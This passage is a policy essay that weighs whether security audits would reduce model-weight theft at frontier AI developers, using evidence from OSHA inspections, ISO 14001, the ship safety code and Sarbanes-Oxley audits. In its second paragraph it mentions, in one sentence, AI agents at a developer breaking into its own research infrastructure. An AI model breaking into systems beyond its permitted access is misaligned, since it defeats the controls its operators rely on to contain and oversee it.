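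A list of the ten biggest breaches with no certified company on it is weak evidence that certification works, because few companies had certificates. There were about 24,000 certificates worldwide in 2014, by PECB's own figures. If 5 per cent of the companies large enough to appear on such a list held one, and certificates had no effect, there would still be a 60 per cent chance that none of the ten was certified (0.95^10). Establishing that a company has no certificate is also hard, because many certificates cover a single subsidiary or data centre. Of the 125 German companies that Mirtsch and colleagues surveyed, only 54 had certified the whole organisation. A certifier who wants the list to look good can treat a partly certified company as uncertified if the breach happened outside the certified part, and still count it as a satisfied customer.

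There is no obvious public comparison from 2025 or 2026 of breach rates at AI companies with and without certification, only individual incidents. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had taken names, email addresses and other details of some API customers from Mixpanel, an outside web analytics company. OpenAI's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate lists the API, and the standard includes controls on suppliers, but the theft took place in Mixpanel's systems. When OpenAI's own agents broke into its research infrastructure in July 2026, they reached an area that the certificate's public description doesn't mention.

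There are too few frontier developers for breach statistics to show whether audits work, even if the statistics improve. The hospitals that Angst and colleagues studied had about two recorded breaches per 100 hospitals a year. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that audits halved such a rate, a researcher would need to follow about 2,300 audited companies and 2,300 unaudited ones for a year. With 15 developers, collecting as much data would take about 300 years. There is also hardly a comparison group, since OpenAI and Anthropic hold much the same certificates.

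Researchers could learn more by measuring things that happen often, such as how many accounts can reach the model weights without permission, how long a forgotten account stays open, or how many minutes pass before someone responds to a dummy file leaving the network. If several developers agreed to start their outside audits in a random order, a year of such measurements might show whether the audits changed anything. Researchers would still need to argue that fewer forgotten accounts lead to fewer thefts, but they would no longer have to rely on managers' impressions to judge whether audits improve these measures.

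## What audits and management systems have achieved in safety, environment and finance

Breach statistics can't show whether audits work, because there are too few frontier developers and breaches are too easy to miss. Other fields have used the same kind of requirement for decades and have much better data. Factories hold certificates for managing safety and pollution, shipping companies must run audited safety systems, and accountants check the financial controls of large listed companies every year. A worker who breaks an arm, for example, knows about it and has a reason to claim compensation. The data are still imperfect, since many factories report their own emissions and a company corrects its accounts only if somebody finds the error.

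### Workplace safety

OHSAS 18001, the leading standard for managing health and safety at work until ISO 45001 replaced it, required a managed process like that of ISO/IEC 27001 and set no limit on injuries. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data on American workplaces. It found that workplaces that already had fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification, so simply comparing certified workplaces with others would have exaggerated the benefits of certification.

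To correct for this, Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. Suppose cases fall from 50 to 36 a year at the certified workplaces and from 50 to 45 at the others. Judging by the second group, the certified workplaces would have had 45 cases without certification, so the estimated effect of certification is a drop from 45 to 36, or 20 per cent. In the actual study, they estimated a 20 per cent reduction in all injuries and illnesses and a 24 per cent reduction in cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work.

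This is a large effect for a standard that prescribes only a process. But matching cannot correct for changes that aren't recorded in the data. For example, a new plant manager might apply for the certificate and replace the most dangerous machines in the same year, and might have replaced them even without the certificate. These companies also chose the standard, so a law that imposed it on reluctant companies might achieve less.

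Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified American manufacturers and also found that safety improved after certification. The gains were larger where operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one step quickly affects the next. This is mildly encouraging for AI developers, whose training clusters are also complex and tightly coupled. However, sales growth and profitability also improved, so some of these companies may simply have been becoming better managed.

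Government inspections have the opposite selection problem, because inspectors often go where there have been accidents or complaints. Inspected workplaces can then look more dangerous than others even if the inspections help. The *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that the usual statistical corrections for this can give highly inaccurate results.

California chose some of its workplace safety inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9 per cent and the cost of compensation claims fell by 26 per cent, with no detectable effect on sales, employment or the firms' survival.

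The design was not quite a randomised experiment. According to a Department of Labor review of the same title, the researchers lacked the list from which the state had drawn the workplaces, so they had to find a comparison group by matching. Inspectors also had some choice over which of the selected workplaces they visited. The department therefore rated the evidence as moderate, although injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections.

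A federal programme provides a cleaner test because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to choose which hazardous workplaces to inspect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, covers 13,251 workplaces in the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces selected for inspection had 3 per cent fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, over the year of the inspection and the next three. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time, so the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

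The 3 per cent figure understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA inspected only about 80 per cent of the selected workplaces and later inspected 24 per cent of those it had not selected. Dividing 3 by the difference between those shares, 0.56, gives a crude corrected estimate of about 5 per cent. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) analysed the same programme over a longer period and estimated that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9 per cent, or 2.4 injuries, over five years. Arnold Ventures' figure was 0.8 injuries. At OSHA's average cost of $3,400 per inspection, the government paid between about $1,400 and $4,250 for each serious injury avoided, which is cheap even on the lower estimate of the benefit.

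### Certificates for environmental management

ISO 14001 is the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 27001. It doesn't limit emissions, so a certified factory can pollute more than its uncertified neighbour.

The American evidence is fairly favourable. Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations in a sample of about 3,700 facilities. Their *Covenants with weak swords* (2005) found that certified plants also reduced their emissions more than others. This is somewhat surprising, because the "weak sword" is the standard's limited power to detect and punish members who ignore it. One explanation is that certified plants still had to answer to government regulators, who could detect and punish violations.

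*The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* compared 66 certified Swedish manufacturers with 50 uncertified ones over 12 years. It accounted for improvements companies made before adopting the standard, and found no statistically significant difference in the rate of improvement in any of six environmental areas. The certified firms may have done better on energy and waste, and the uncertified firms on air emissions. With so few firms, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit, though it would probably have detected a large one.

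Some companies get the certificate without changing how they work. Olivier Boiral interviewed people at certified Canadian factories and described much of the system as ceremonial, with documents that satisfied auditors but had little to do with daily work. Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found that certified plants that used the standard in daily practice had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly. A study that averages the two kinds of plant can therefore find little effect even if the standard works well for some of them.

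Experience with the standard and firm size also seem to matter. Among electronics factories between 1996 and 2001, early adopters had lower emissions, and emissions were lower the longer a factory had operated under the standard. Among US transport equipment manufacturers, the evidence of reduced on-site pollution was stronger for large firms than for small ones. Large firms can more easily afford specialists to act on audit findings.

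A firm's reason for seeking a certificate may also matter. A heavy polluter might want one to reduce public pressure or avoid inspections, and it can achieve that without reducing its pollution much. Christmann and Glen Taylor surveyed Chinese firms certified under the ISO 9000 quality standard and found that firms implemented it more fully when customers cared about it, monitored them and could penalise them. Buyers of AI services may put similar pressure on providers to protect customer data, but they have much less reason to check how well providers protect unreleased weights.

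### Safety management at sea

All these certificates are voluntary, but shipping has a compulsory system that resembles what an AI security law might require. In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry blamed the company's management as well as the crew. Governments responded with the International Safety Management Code, which became mandatory for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers in 1998 and for most other large cargo ships in 2002.

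Under the code, a shipping company writes procedures for safe operation, reports accidents and near misses, and audits itself at least once a year. The state where its ships are registered, or a private body acting for that state, issues the company a five-year certificate and checks the company every year. Each ship also has its own five-year certificate and is checked at least once during that period.

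Ernestos Tzannatos and Dimitris Kokotos compared accidents on Greek ships before and after the code took effect and found a reduction in accidents due to human error, the kind the code was meant to prevent. But crew training rules, navigation equipment and inspections in foreign ports, among other things, also changed between the two periods. The study supports the view that compulsory management systems can help, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from this one.

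### Yearly audits of financial controls

Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the law that created the PCAOB, requires managers of listed companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting, such as a rule that two people must approve large payments. Section 404(b) requires the company's outside auditor to test those controls and give an opinion every year. Many smaller and newer companies are exempt from Section 404(b), so researchers can compare companies that only assess themselves with companies that an auditor also checks.

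A common way to measure failure is to count restatements, in which companies publicly correct accounts they have already issued. According to the *Journal of Accountancy*, restatements rose by 66 per cent to 1,600 in 2005, soon after the audits began, and peaked at 1,784 in 2006. By 2009 they had fallen to a ten-year low. We would expect this pattern if auditors first uncovered old errors and companies then made fewer new ones, but it doesn't prove that this happened.

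Audit Analytics' *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (2009) reported that companies that had declared their controls effective later restated their accounts 46 per cent more often if only managers, and not auditors, had assessed the controls. Company size and age explain some of that gap. The Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) reported that the yearly rate of serious restatements from 2014 to 2016 averaged 2.5 per cent at small companies exempt from control audits, 2.7 per cent at audited mid-sized companies and 1.5 per cent at the largest companies, also audited. Newer companies, which were exempt, had the highest rate, 4 per cent.

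*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated how often companies exempt from outside audits of their controls wrongly reported that those controls worked. According to *Section 404b auditor attestation real costs* (2018), a summary on the website freewritings.law, the estimate was 9.3 per cent of exempt companies that reported effective controls. An outside audit would reduce this to 5.8 per cent, eliminating a little over a third of the false reports.

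In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, exempted most companies with revenue below $100 million from a separate audit of their internal controls. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2024) compared those companies with others just above the limit and found no sign that the exempt companies' controls or accounts had got worse. This is probably better evidence on today's audits than the studies from the 2000s, because auditors now have to consider controls during an ordinary financial audit too. It is weaker evidence on what would happen if nobody outside the company had ever tested its controls, which is closer to the position of many AI developers' research clusters.

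The audits are expensive for small companies. GAO found that audit fees at 98 companies rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year they lost their exemption. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used another size limit to compare similar companies and found that section 404 led companies to report earnings more cautiously but reduced the market value of small firms.

Ge and colleagues' estimates were more favourable to audits. They estimated that exemptions saved companies $388 million in fees between 2007 and 2014, but that companies lost more than this, $719 million, in operating performance because they left weaknesses uncorrected. Share prices also took longer to reflect a further $935 million of bad news. This delay is not a loss to the economy in the same sense, since investors who sold before the news came out avoided a loss that the buyers then suffered.

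The SEC proposed much wider exemptions in May 2026. Its *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) estimates that 1,596 companies, about 60 per cent of those now required to have their controls audited, would no longer need the audit. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) reports that accounting firms were trying to protect more than $400 million in fees, or about $250,000 per company. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected in a letter to the SEC that the exemption would cover some very large companies, including GE Vernova, which has about 75,000 employees.

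Fewer than 6 per cent of exempt companies choose to have these audits. The SEC sees this as a sign that most of them think the cost exceeds the benefit, but cautions that companies may ignore benefits to others, such as greater confidence among investors generally. This caution applies even more to a developer deciding whether to pay for a security audit, because the theft of model weights may mostly harm others.

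### Where the effects appeared

The most convincing improvements came where outsiders checked actual conditions and could act on what they found. OSHA's inspectors visit the shop floor and can impose fines. The Gujarat auditors measured smoke for a regulator that could close a plant, and accounting firms did better work on controls after public inspectors criticised them. Voluntary certificates also helped in some studies, but less reliably, and mainly at companies that used the system in daily work. A security law that required only a certificate would leave out much of what probably made the other schemes effective.

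The hazards in workplace safety were also familiar. An inspector who has seen many unguarded saws knows what a guard should look like and roughly how many injuries it prevents. Much of AI security also involves familiar mistakes, such as forgotten accounts, missing updates and the open internet connection in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, so experience from workplace safety applies to them fairly directly.

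### Attackers who adapt

Intruders search for weaknesses to exploit, whereas workplace accidents happen without anyone looking for a missing guard. If a factory has ten equally dangerous machines, fixing a fault that an audit finds in one of them removes a tenth of the injuries. The benefit of closing one of ten possible routes to a developer's model weights depends on how many routes the intruder tries.

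| Faults left | Injuries, compared with ten faults | Chance of theft if the intruder tries three routes | Chance of theft if the intruder tries all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 92% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 53% | 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An audit that fixes half the faults in a factory would prevent many injuries, but one that fixes half the faults at an AI developer would do little to prevent theft, because a persistent attacker can look for the faults that remain. It would help more against a criminal who gives up after three attempts than against an intelligence service that can keep trying for a year. A 20 per cent reduction in injuries therefore doesn't imply a 20 per cent reduction in thefts.

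The table's assumption that an intruder needs only one open route is often too pessimistic, because many intruders have to complete several steps and the company can catch them at any one. If a thief must get past three independent alarms and each has a 50 per cent chance of stopping the theft, the thief succeeds 12.5 per cent of the time. If audits and drills raise each alarm's chance to 80 per cent, these moderate improvements multiply, and the thief succeeds 0.8 per cent of the time. This works only if the alarms are independent, and a capable attacker will look for a way to disable all three at once, such as using an administrator's account.

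Of the three fields, finance is the best comparison for security against a deliberate opponent, because a dishonest manager knows what auditors check and can plan around it. GAO cites a 2017 study of 127 accounting frauds in which auditors had reported serious control weaknesses beforehand in only 36 cases (28 per cent). It also cites research in which 66 per cent of companies that had to restate their accounts had earlier received a favourable opinion on their controls. Only about 3 per cent of restatements involved fraud, so the evidence that audits reduce restatements is mostly about honest mistakes.

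### Rare disasters

The safety studies mostly count ordinary injuries, such as slips and falls, which may have little to do with the risk of a disaster. In 2004 BP's Texas City refinery had the lowest injury rate in its history. In March 2005 a tower there overflowed with flammable liquid, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. An independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had taken its improving injury rates as a sign that its control of explosions and major leaks was acceptable.

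An AI developer could make the same mistake. It might report fewer lost laptops, faster updates and fewer staff clicking on phishing emails while a state agency prepares to recruit one of the 12 people who can read the weights. Measures such as the number of accounts with access to the weights are more relevant, because they concern how the weights could be stolen, which is the loss people fear most.

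### A few very large firms

OSHA can inspect only a small share of American workplaces each year, so its choice of workplaces matters greatly. Johnson and colleagues estimated that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most. Choosing those with the highest expected number of injuries would have worked nearly as well. A regulator responsible for 15 frontier developers could have all of them audited each year, but it would have to choose which systems the auditors examine most closely. The clusters that hold unreleased weights would be an obvious place to start.

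The small number of frontier developers also makes it harder for auditors to learn from experience. Safety inspectors learn from thousands of visits which faults lead to injuries, and accounting firms can compare a client with hundreds of similar companies. Auditors of frontier developers will have few companies to compare and may have few thefts to learn from. Sharing near misses between developers, as the shipping code requires within each company, could make up for some of this, but developers would have to trust one another and the auditors with details of their weaknesses.

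Cost, at least, is a weaker objection for these firms than for small listed companies. A $1 million audit would be worth the money if one in a thousand such audits prevented a $1 billion loss, though the evidence from factories, ships and accounts cannot establish whether that would happen.
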